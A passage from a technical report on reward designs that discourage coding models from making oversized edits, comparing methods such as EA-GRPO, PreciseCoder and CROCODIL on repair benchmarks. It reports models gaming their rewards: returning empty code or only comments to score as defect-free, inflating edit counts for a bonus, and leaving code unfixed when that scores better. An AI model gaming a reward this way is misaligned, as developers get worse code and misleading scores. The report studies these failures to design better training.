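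They would also need several runs of each copy. Across three runs with the same reward and data, the no-edit rate of Zhan and colleagues' 4B model had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is larger than some of the differences in the previous section.

Collecting the votes would be the expensive part, but the cost isn't prohibitive. Zhan and colleagues' DPO runs needed only about 7,500 pairs. If three developers spent five minutes each on every pair, the judging would take 1,875 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A reward model might need more pairs. Companies that sell coding agents could collect far more votes from their own users, and they may already have run some version of this comparison without publishing it.

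## Rewards that charge for unneeded code

An obvious remedy for bloated patches is a reward that penalizes oversized edits. But a developer then has to decide what size is right for each task, and keep the penalty small enough that the model doesn't learn to avoid it by failing or doing nothing.

An early design, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), used no tests. It trained a model on changes from GitHub and scored each patch from 0 to 1 by how closely its text resembled the developer's patch. A sprawling patch scores low because most of its text has no counterpart in the developer's. But a correct fix that takes a different approach also scores low. The rule also gives almost full marks to a near-copy of the developer's patch that contains one fatal mistake. Later designs keep the tests and add a reward term for the edit itself.

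### Charging only the attempts that pass

Ke and colleagues charge for large edits only among passing attempts, and only on programs the model can usually repair. Their method, edit-aware GRPO (EA-GRPO), scores a group of attempts at one buggy program as follows:

1. If the share of passing attempts is below a threshold α, each attempt gets the usual 1 or 0.
2. Otherwise, each passing attempt *i* gets a penalty that depends on how its edit cost *D<sub>i</sub>* compares with the other passing attempts:

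$$P_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right)$$

3. A passing attempt then scores 1 − β*P<sub>i</sub>*, and a failing one still scores 0.

The best settings tested were α = 0.8 and β = 0.05, so a passing attempt never scores below 0.95. Even this small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts all pass, four with 2-line edits and four with 10-line edits. Their rewards are 0.987 and 0.963, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1. The long patches are discouraged as strongly as if they had failed, and a smaller β would give the same result. If one of the short attempts fails instead, the remaining short patches score +0.42, the long ones +0.35 and the failure −2.64. Edit size alone therefore determines the scores when every attempt passes, but makes only a small difference between passing attempts when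 some fail.

This reward reversed most of the damage that Ke and colleagues had seen under tests alone:

| Model and language | Pass rate, tests alone | Pass rate, EA-GRPO | Minimal fixes, tests alone | Minimal fixes, EA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

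The 3B model in Verilog gained the least. About 71% of its passing fixes were minimal, slightly below the 74% before any training. Its fixes passed only about half the time, so few groups can have reached the 80% threshold at which the penalty for unneeded code applies.

The threshold may matter less than the strength of the penalty. When Ke and colleagues removed the threshold and applied the penalty to every group, the 7B model's Python results barely changed (90.7% passing, 81.7% minimal). When they kept the threshold and raised the penalty's strength, β, to 0.25, both figures fell, to 88.8% and 77.9%.

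The 7B model doesn't seem to have avoided the per-line penalty by cramming several statements onto one line. In Verilog, 67.7% of its attempts were minimal fixes when measured in tokens, compared with 68.1% when measured in lines.

A drawback of EA-GRPO is that it makes the model's repairs less varied. Given ten attempts at a Python bug, the 3B model produced at least one working repair 81.1% of the time after EA-GRPO, compared with 88.4% after test-only training and 86.5% before any training. Developers who sample many patches and keep the best would therefore find a working one less often.

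### Charging for distance from the known fix

EA-GRPO compares attempts with each other, so it never needs to know the right size. Zhu and colleagues compare each repair with the known smallest fix:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.2 & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

A passing repair scores 0.1 − *e*, where *e* is the excess edit distance, and a failing one scores −0.2, so the two scores are equal when *e* = 0.3. The longer patch for the `average` function at the start of this report has an excess of 0.32, so it scores −0.22, slightly worse than a patch that doesn't work. The smallest fix scores 0.1.

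This rule harshly penalizes the model when it can fix a bug only by rewriting the code. A rewrite that passes 90% of the time with an excess of 0.35 has an expected reward of −0.245, so the model would get a higher reward for returning the broken program. The problem was probably rare in practice, since even the model trained on correctness alone had an average excess of only 0.189.

The −0.2 reward for failure also makes the model attempt a repair. An unchanged program has a negative excess because it differs less from the buggy code than the known fix does. In the `average` example, the excess would be −0.18, so without the rule for failures, leaving the program unchanged would earn 0.28.

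The model trained on this reward passed 78.2% of tasks with kinds of bug absent from training, compared with 73.5% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. Its excess edit distance (0.050) and added cognitive complexity (0.185) were both about a quarter as large. Its score on LiveCodeBench rose by 0.6 points. A model trained to imitate the known fixes passed 93.2% of tasks with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% with new ones, and its LiveCodeBench score fell by 14.9 points.

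Zhu and colleagues also tried penalizing complexity directly. Added complexity ended at 0.769, higher than with a reward for correctness alone, and excess edit distance rose to 0.151. They suggest that complexity is too coarse a measure for small repairs. Most one-line fixes don't change it, so it would seldom distinguish a good patch from a slightly bloated one.

### Multiplying size by success

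Zhong and colleagues use the developer's own change as the yardstick in CROCODIL. They train a model to edit Rust functions that another model wrote, because they found that models usually make larger edits to each other's code than to their own. The size of an edit is

$$D = (\text{characters changed} + 1)(\text{lines changed} + 1)$$

and the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.33 \, D_{\text{model}}/D_{\text{developer}}}$$

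The first factor, *R*<sub>exec</sub>, gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests that the function passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour. A fully correct edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75. A correct edit with twice as many characters and lines has roughly four times the *D* and scores 0.43.

Multiplication ensures that a tiny edit earns nothing if the code no longer builds or passes any tests. But the model can still earn a good score by doing nothing. An unchanged function that builds and passes its old tests has an *R*<sub>exec</sub> of 0.6 and a size factor of almost 1, so it scores almost 0.6. A correct edit scores below 0.6 once its *D* is about twice the developer's, which takes only 42% more characters and 42% more lines.

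The trained model did become less likely to edit, returning 19.94% of functions unchanged and often skipping requested renames. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the similarity term, though the credit for old tests probably contributed. An unchanged function doesn't always earn 0.6, because it often fails to build with the rest of the pull request. Developers could weaken the incentive to leave code unchanged by giving credit for old tests only when at least one new test passes.

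CROCODIL still improved the model overall. The model's average edit size fell from between 0.45 and 0.54 to between 0.15 and 0.24, depending on which model had written the code, on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit that any of seven editors made to a function and 1 is the largest. Some of that drop came from needed edits that the model no longer made. On Qwen3.5's functions that it edited successfully both before and after training, the decline was smaller, from 0.31 to 0.22. The share of edits passing every test rose for code by four of the five models, including from 16.9% to 19.1% for code by Qwen3.5, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% for code by the trained model's own base version.

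### Checking what each edit does

A charge for size treats a useless line and a useful one alike. Zhan and colleagues instead reward edits that demonstrably repair something. Their method, PreciseCoder, matches each block of edited lines to a planted bug and tests it separately, as in the calculation of edit precision. The reward combines the test result with F₁, the harmonic mean of edit precision and recall:

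$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{pass} + \tfrac{1}{3}F_1$$

If the patched program passes the tests, recall counts as 1, because the patch must have repaired every bug. The smallest fix for `average` scores 1, and the longer patch, with a precision of 20%, scores 0.78. An attempt that repairs one of two bugs with a single-line edit fails the tests but scores 0.22, so the model can learn something from a group of attempts that all fail.

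Zhan and colleagues chose F₁ because it conflicts less with correctness. In samples from the untrained models, small edits were only weakly correlated with passing, while F₁ had a correlation above 0.62 with passing and, among attempts that passed, above 0.82 with small edits. The correlation with passing is less impressive than it looks, because F₁ includes recall, which nearly measures whether the program works.

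The method also standardizes the test result and F₁ separately within each group before adding them. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with six attempts per group, every passing attempt then outranks every failing one if F₁'s weight is below 0.37.

They also trained the 4B model with other combinations of the same terms. When a combination adds a test result and another term, the weights are again two thirds and one third.

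| Reward | Pass rate | Edit precision | Edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| Tests × precision | 52.6% | 63.1% | 3.3 |
| F₁ alone | 50.0% | 70.1% | 2.5 |
| Tests + precision | 52.3% | 69.0% | 2.6 |
| Tests + recall | 57.2% | 52.2% | 3.8 |
| Tests + F₁ (PreciseCoder) | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |

Surprisingly, adding recall to the tests cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.8 and gave the highest pass rate in the table, even though recall doesn't penalize extra lines. This is probably because rewrites are hard to match to individual bugs, so they often get no credit even when they work. The 27B model's results after test-only training suggest this too. Its average recall (71.0%) was lower than its pass rate (76.3%), which is possible only if some passing programs didn't get full credit. In this version, recall doesn't automatically count as 1 for a passing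 program, so it indirectly penalizes rewriting. Most of the reduction in lines may therefore come from requiring edits to work locally, with precision removing the last line or so.

### The methods on the same bugs

Zhan and colleagues compared their reward with EA-GRPO and with RECAP, a method that trims patches after the model has written them. Luo, Keung and colleagues introduced RECAP in *Refine After Generation* (2026). It leaves the coding model unchanged and trains a second, smaller model to turn a bloated patch into a concise one.

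To make training examples, Luo and colleagues had a language model inflate developers' patches with needless helpers, rewrites and checks. They also included some already concise patches so that the refiner would learn to leave those alone. After supervised training, they used DPO, with the developer's patch as the preferred output and the refiner's own larger patches as the rejected ones. With four repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, the average patch changed 242% more lines than the developer's before RECAP and 4% more after. The systems resolved at least as many issues as before, and one resolved 42 more.

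These are the results on Zhan and colleagues' 1,205 held-out tasks and 1,512 correct programs:

| Model and method | Pass rate | Edited lines | Edit precision | No-edit rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tests alone | 55.1% | 13.8 | 30.0% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| 4B, EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 3.7 | 58.6% | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 4B, RECAP | 38.1% | 2.9 | 59.8% | 39.6% | 18.2% |
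| 9B, tests alone | 63.9% | 11.9 | 41.7% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| 9B, EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 3.5 | 67.0% | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| 9B, PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 67.7% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| 9B, RECAP | 47.6% | 2.7 | 66.1% | 44.1% | 15.7% |
| 27B, tests alone | 76.3% | 7.9 | 43.2% | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 2.7 | 77.0% | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 79.2% | 45.8% | 11.1% |

All three remedies cut the average edit to about three lines. PreciseCoder keeps the pass rate about level with test-only training, while EA-GRPO loses 1.8 points at 4B and 4.6 at 9B but gains one at 27B. The 4B loss could be noise, since PreciseCoder's pass rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across three runs at that size. The comparison may also be a little unfair to EA-GRPO, because Zhan and colleagues used the settings that had worked best on a different model and different bugs, and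 Ke and colleagues warn that the best settings vary with the difficulty of the data.

RECAP's refiner slightly raised the pass rate of the repairs it was given while removing most of the edited lines. Those repairs came from the untrained model and passed only 36.5% of the time at 4B and 41.2% at 9B. This low starting point explains why RECAP's pass rates are much lower than the others, although Zhan and colleagues present the gap as a tradeoff for optimizing size. The table doesn't show what the refiner would do to repairs from the test-trained model.

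PreciseCoder takes more resources to run than a plain size penalty. Checking the edits added 5–7% to training time, and every training task needs a reference fix.

### Beyond planted bugs

PreciseCoder trained its models only on one-line bugs in single files, but they also made smaller edits on the 484 tasks with multi-line or repository-level bugs. The average edit on those tasks fell from 37.8 lines to 10.8 for the 4B model and from 18.4 to 6.8 for the 27B model. Pass rates rose by 10 to 13 points over the untrained models.

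On the real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, the 9B PreciseCoder model resolved 32.7%, compared with 28.1% after test-only training and 27.1% after EA-GRPO. Its successful patches changed 29% more lines than the human fixes, compared with 58% more for the test-only model and 37% more for the EA-GRPO model. The difference in patch size was much smaller at 27B, where PreciseCoder changed 42% more lines than the human fixes and the test-only model changed 47% more.

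Zhu and colleagues tested their Python-trained models on real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection, each confined to a single method. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3 and the 14B model's from 40.3 to 34.5, while both pass rates fell by 0.4 points. The 4B model repaired only about 7% of the bugs and the 14B model about 15%, so the averages come from a small and probably easy set of repairs.

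PreciseCoder also got better at leaving correct code alone, even though none of its training programs was correct. Its reasoning suggests that it learned to consider more possible bugs and reject them. On correct programs, the 9B model proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 10.8 for the test-only model. It left the code unchanged on 68% of the programs where it proposed the most and 21% of those where it proposed the fewest.

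EA-GRPO's 27B model, trained with a pure size penalty, edited fewer correct programs than the test-only model but broke more of them, 16.6% against 12.6%. About 30% of its edits to correct code caused a failure, compared with 17% for the test-only model. This may be because a rewrite can leave behaviour unchanged, whereas a one-line "fix" to a correct line usually changes what the program does. PreciseCoder's edits to correct code caused a failure 20% of the time, but it made fewer edits, so it broke the fewest programs overall. On real repositories where the issue was already fixed, PreciseCoder's 27B model broke 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for the test-only model.

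### Why a token penalty is different

Developers often penalize the total number of tokens in a response, as Cursor does, mainly to save time and money. Zhong and colleagues describe another version, GR3, which scales an attempt's reward by how its length compares with its group's average. They borrowed GR3's form for CROCODIL but replaced response length with edit size.

Penalizing edit size rather than total tokens matters because the two can move in opposite directions, as they did when PreciseCoder's models learned to reason longer and edit less. Those models also returned the complete program however little they changed, so a one-line fix used about as many tokens as a rewrite that left the program the same length. A penalty on total tokens would have discouraged the extra reasoning without rewarding the smaller edit.

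Cutting the reasoning might even have made the edits larger. When Zhan and colleagues gave the untrained 9B model the trained model's reasoning and had it answer immediately, its average edit fell to 6.5 lines. Adding the same reasoning to the prompts of two stronger models raised edit precision by 12.4 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 4.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and their pass rates hardly changed. Much of the improvement evidently came from the search for the fault, which a token penalty would discourage.

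### When doing nothing pays

Models can also learn to write too little code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward based on a program that scans code for defects, such as security holes or missing type annotations. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to return empty code or only comments, which got full marks because they contained no defects.

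Their remedy, REAL, averages the quality score with the share of tests passed and gives −1 to code that doesn't run. Averaging still leaves some reward for evasion. If an empty program counts as running, it scores 1 for quality and 0 for tests, for an average of 0.5. A program that passes every test but has one detected defect also averages 0.5, because REAL's quality score is all or nothing. Multiplying the two scores instead would give both programs 0.

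Kadam found the same pattern across the literature: training on a single automated measure of quality encourages models to game that measure, including by writing trivial code. The size rewards differ a good deal in how well they resist such gaming. The table applies them to the `average` function. EA-GRPO's figures are for a group where passing attempts are evenly split between the two patches, and CROCODIL's are for an unchanged program that builds and passes its old tests.

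| Reward | Smallest fix | Longer working patch | Program left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EA-GRPO | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| CROCODIL | 0.75 | about 0.1 | about 0.6 |
| PreciseCoder | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |

EA-GRPO and PreciseCoder give any working patch a higher reward than no patch. With the other two size rewards, a model that can fix the bug only with the longer patch earns more by leaving it unfixed.

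Rewarding more edits can also backfire. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a rule meant to encourage useful multi-part changes, which gave a small bonus to responses with several separate edits and a small penalty to responses with only one. The nine models trained with this rule made more edits than nine trained without it, but their median acceptance rate was lower and fewer of their edits were valid. This happened even though the bonus also required a quality score of at least 0.7 from a language model. The paper calls the result reward hacking and recommends removing the rule.

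### When nobody knows the smallest fix

A size reward is easiest to design when the right answer is completely known. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a model that merges a suggested snippet into an existing file, a task with an exact correct result. Its reward is

$$r = \max(0,\; 1 - 0.25 \times \text{patch errors} - 0.35 \times \text{side effects})$$

The reward penalizes an unrequested change more than a mistake in the requested one, and three side effects reduce the reward to zero. The released and deployed model was trained with this reward, so directly penalizing unneeded changes is practical, at least for this narrow job.

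Zhu and colleagues exclude new features and refactoring from their study because large changes in that kind of work can be intentional. PreciseCoder can use as its reference a model-written fix that passes the tests, but it still needs separate faults to match edits against. A missing feature, such as a login page, has no such faults.

CROCODIL's reference point, the developer's patch, is available for any merged pull request, including one that adds a feature. But developers write bloated patches too. When Luo and colleagues had a language model check 11,821 developer patches for RECAP's training data, it judged only 4,109 (35%) to be minimal and free of padding. The model may have been too strict, but a reward based on the size of developers' patches would probably allow a fair amount of bloat on some tasks and penalize reasonable edits on others.

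A reward can also penalize unneeded code without a reference, as EA-GRPO does by comparing attempts with each other. *BoostAPR* uses a simpler method when it scores patches to train its reward models. It subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the edit, up to a cap. The cap limits the penalty on tasks that need a lot of code, but once an edit reaches it, extra lines add no further penalty.

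Both approaches depend heavily on the tests. Suppose eight attempts at a login page all pass, and the shortest one omits a limit on repeated password guesses, which no test checks. EA-GRPO would give that attempt the highest score, and the model would learn to leave out whatever the tests don't cover. Using planted bugs largely avoids this problem because the rest of the program already exists and a small edit leaves it intact.

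*TRIM* (2026) offers another possible baseline by defining the ideal patch as the shortest one that can be derived from the agent's own patch and still does the task correctly. A reward could penalize the difference between the two patches, which would allow for different approaches to the same feature. The penalty would have to cover the fix itself, since *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that most unneeded code is part of the fix and not leftover debugging code.

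However, trimming can miss over-engineered code whose parts depend on each other. For example, an agent might build an elaborate plug-in system for a feature that needed one function. If removing any part of the system broke the feature, trimming would leave it in place and the reward wouldn't penalize it. Finding the shortest version also takes many test runs per attempt.

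## How much unneeded code current agents write

Companies don't publish the exact mix of rewards behind their coding models, so measurements of these models can't separate the effects of test-based and preference-based rewards. They can still show how much unneeded code the models write and make some explanations less likely. The results seem to conflict. Many models change far more than necessary when fixing a bug in a single function, but agents' code in real repositories is about as necessary as developers' code.

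### Repairs to single functions

Zhu and colleagues tested deployed models on 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines. They used a script to plant one or two bugs in each function, and no known fix changes more than two lines. The prompt gave the specification and the buggy function, then ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function."

One of these functions had an off-by-one boundary error, and changing one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the input, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. The researchers then gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median patch added between 2 and 60 lines, so the task didn't require a large patch.

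The differences are just as large over the full set of tasks. The table shows results for some of the reasoning models, first with the plain request and then with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added.

| Model | Pass rate, plain → preserving | Excess edit distance, plain → preserving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% → 92.0% | 0.060 → 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% → 93.0% | 0.075 → 0.059 |
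| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% → 87.7% | 0.145 → 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% → 89.0% | 0.149 → 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% → 77.0% | 0.265 → 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% → 83.3% | 0.299 → 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% → 81.0% | 0.395 → 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% → 78.5% | 0.438 → 0.228 |

Larger edits were not associated with higher pass rates. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With the plain request, every combination with an excess below 0.1 passed at least 84% of the tasks, and every one above 0.3 passed at most 77%. The excess is measured only on repairs that passed, so failed rewrites can't explain the pattern. A test-based reward favours large edits only where they pass more often, and there is no sign of that here. The habit could still come from training on other tasks where rewriting did increase the reward, since the rewriting by Ke and colleagues' model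 carried over from Python to Verilog.

To see what the largest rewrites contained, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, from five models. A repair could have several labels:

- 64% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks;
- 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the existing code;
- 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects;
- 24% added features such as extra plotting.

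GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of these repairs itself. Without them, the share with defensive checks falls to 53%, which means about 81% of GPT-5.5's own repairs had such checks. Rewrites this large made up only 6.5% of all passing repairs, and about a third of passing repairs changed no more than the known fix did. Among the repairs in between, with an excess of 0.1 to 0.3, defensive checks were three times as common as fresh solutions. Training against hidden tests would be expected to produce defensive checks, but so would training on scores from a judge who likes thorough error handling.

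The preservation clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added cognitive complexity by 27%. It also raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the 50 combinations. Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. When Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a budget of three lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and its pass rate stayed at about 79%. These models can therefore make small repairs but often don't by default. The request may be partly responsible, because both versions of the prompt include "complete my function", which can be read as an invitation to add things.

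*Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports similar differences even though its main prompt includes an instruction to make minimal edits. On 5,751 programs with planted one-line bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed about 76% of the time, but edit precision was 72% for Claude and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex. These figures understate precision on ordinary bugs because the benchmark leaves out 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. Without the instruction to make minimal edits, precision fell for every model. It fell by 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two most precise models, and to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

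Models that could revise their work up to three times passed more often, but their edits were mostly no more precise, even when they could see the tests and error messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision.

Newer models did better on the benchmark's 484 multi-line and repository-level bugs. Precision rose from 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 61% for GPT-5.5, and from 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pass rates rose by about 16 points in both cases. Nobody outside the companies knows what changed in training, but pass rates and precision can evidently rise together.

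These two studies also give some mixed evidence on whether longer reasoning leads to larger edits. Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on tasks that both versions passed. With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models, though it made GPT-5.5's repairs noticeably more complex. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the thinking versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 passed more often than the ordinary versions but were 3 to 5 points less precise. Test-only training had a similar effect in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. But the thinking versions could also write four times as much output, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference in training.

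### Patches to whole repositories

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, by three Microsoft researchers, examines 7,660 successful runs on repository work by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All the models worked through GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. In 6,728 runs, the agent resolved an issue from SWE-bench Verified. In the other 932, it completed a task from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer jobs, mostly new features, in five programming languages.

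The researchers decided which code was needed by removing it and seeing what broke:

1. They replayed the agent's edits in order and recorded which step last wrote each line.
2. They split the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. Two blocks with only one unchanged line between them counted as one.
3. They sorted the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and comments or formatting.
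4. They undid one block, left the rest of the patch in place and reran the task's tests. If a test failed, the block was needed, and if everything still passed, it wasn't.
5. They repeated the fourth step for every block, then did the same with the developers' patches.

The last step matters because developers also write code that no test requires.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developer outside test files, and 0.86 times as many when only code is counted. The raw ratio is 2.33, but it includes the tests that agents wrote and not the ones that developers wrote. Of the agents' extra edits (tests, plus other blocks that the task didn't need), 61% were tests, 13% were documentation and only 21% were code. On DeepSWE, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

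The added tests were useful overall. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' finished code and ran different sets of tests against it. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests. A reviewer still has to read the agents' tests, but counting them as bloat would be odd.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of agents' code blocks were needed, compared with 86.4% of developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers did, and three versions of Gemini Flash left significantly more. On DeepSWE, the shares were about equal, at 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

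### What counts as needed

Part of the gap between functions and repositories comes from the unit of measurement. The longer patch to the `average` function at the start of this report added a check for empty input and renamed a variable, and its edit precision was 20%. Only one unchanged line separates the new check from the other edits, so the revert-and-retest method would treat the whole patch as a single block. Undoing that block brings back the bug, so all of it would count as needed and the patch would score 100%. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair might well score close to 100% too.

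Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one code block, and such a patch always gets full marks. Among patches with several code blocks, the needed share drops to about 75% for agents and 73% for developers. The method is therefore good at finding separate additions elsewhere in the code but poor at finding a bloated rewrite of the lines that contained the bug. It can also overcount unneeded code. If two blocks do the same job, both count as unneeded because either can be removed as long as the other stays.

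The tests matter as well. In a stricter check, a language model wrote small scripts that ran the code with and without each supposedly unneeded block. About 89% of the agents' blocks changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error on an unusual input. The scripts also ran on the developer's version, which allows three definitions of a needed block:

| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
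|---|---|---|
| removing it makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| or it changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents do 2.3 points better than developers under the first definition and 4.5 points worse under the second. The second definition favours developers because it uses their own patch as the standard. Any block of theirs that changes behaviour counts as needed, while a sensible check that only the agent added counts as unneeded. But the reversal also reflects a real difference, since many of the developers' untested blocks were part of the intended fix, whereas 45% of the agents' untested blocks changed something the developer had left alone.

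Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Zhu and colleagues compared repairs with the smallest known fix, which is a stricter standard than a developer's patch. They also removed comments before measuring and looked only at the function itself, so their excess can't come from comments or added tests. A ten-line function with a full specification is easier to rewrite than a function in a large repository, which has callers that a rewrite could break. The repository study also tested a newer generation of models, none of which appeared in the two studies of planted bugs. Measuring the same patches both ways would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

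### Where the unneeded code comes from

Forgetting to clean up after debugging is unlikely to explain most of the unneeded code that agents write. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* finds that 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified came from steps in which the agent was writing its intended fix, and 11% from later revisions. Only 154 blocks, about 4%, came from steps in which it was exploring, reproducing the bug or trying something out. The method assigns each block to the last step that touched it, so debugging code that the agent later reworked counts as part of the fix. Even if every revision counted as debugging, the debugging share would be only about 15%.

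The software around the model doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When some of the same models worked in Claude Code, Codex CLI or other agents, their average share of needed code changed by less than one percentage point. The share varied much more between models, from 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. This points to training, though any part of it could be responsible.

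On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The rank correlation between success and the needed share was −0.59 across 17 models, and −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified it was only −0.10. The DeepSWE result fits the idea that more training on tests raises both success and bloat. But stronger models may also handle real cases that the tests overlook, and the researchers ran their stricter check only on SWE-bench Verified. The 17 models also come from only four companies, so they aren't independent evidence. Even models with similar success rates can differ in how much unneeded code they leave. Kimi K3 solved 66% of the tasks with 82% of its code needed, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% with 73% needed.

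The same researchers tried three ways to cut the unneeded code without using the benchmark's tests. Stopping the agent when its own tests first passed hardly helped, because most of the unneeded code was already there. They also asked models to justify every block of a patch and drop the ones they couldn't justify. Finally, they used a program that undid each block in turn and left it out if the available tests still passed. The results below use the second definition of need.

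| Cleanup method | Unneeded blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews the patch | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the repository's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning found about twice as much unneeded code as the models found, but it broke roughly one patch in nine even with the repository's tests. It also worked on only 2,495 patches, because most runs had no suitable test command. More than half of what it removed was needed, usually for behaviour that no available test covered. Unless it had better tests, a training reward that penalized whatever this kind of pruning removes would penalize needed code more often than unneeded code.

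When asked to review and justify their own code, the models dropped 40.5% of the untested blocks that made changes the developer hadn't made, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's fix. This suggests that they can identify some of the unneeded code, though they still kept most of it.

### Code that agents extend again and again

Bloat can also build up over several requests, which a benchmark of single patches can't measure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each presented in three to eight stages. The agent writes a program for the first specification, then extends its own code at each later stage without seeing the tests or its earlier conversation.

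They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Each function *f* contributes

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where *CC*, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths. Verbosity rose from the first stage to the last in 75.5% of runs, and erosion in 77%.

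Agents' code averaged 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.19 and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python repositories. The comparison is rough because the agents built small programs from scratch in a few large steps, while people have maintained many of those repositories for years. Erosion rose over time in human code too, in 53% of the repositories.

Much of the decline came from adding to old code without reorganizing it. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches, when one shared helper would have been enough. Across the benchmark, duplication almost doubled during a run, while the density of the wasteful patterns barely changed.

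This is nearly the opposite of over-editing, and the models rank differently on it:

| Model | Excess edit distance on planted bugs | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.5 made large edits to Zhu and colleagues' functions but had the lowest verbosity and erosion of all 15 models here. Opus 4.7 made small repairs and accumulated more clutter. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 fit the same pattern. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it might hold because avoiding duplication can require more editing. For example, copying a branch to support an eighth option takes a few lines, while replacing seven copies with one helper means editing all of them. A reward that penalised every edited line would favour the copy.

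Test-based and preference-based rewards normally don't measure how hard the code is to extend. A test or a judge scores the finished task, and this difficulty appears only with the next request.

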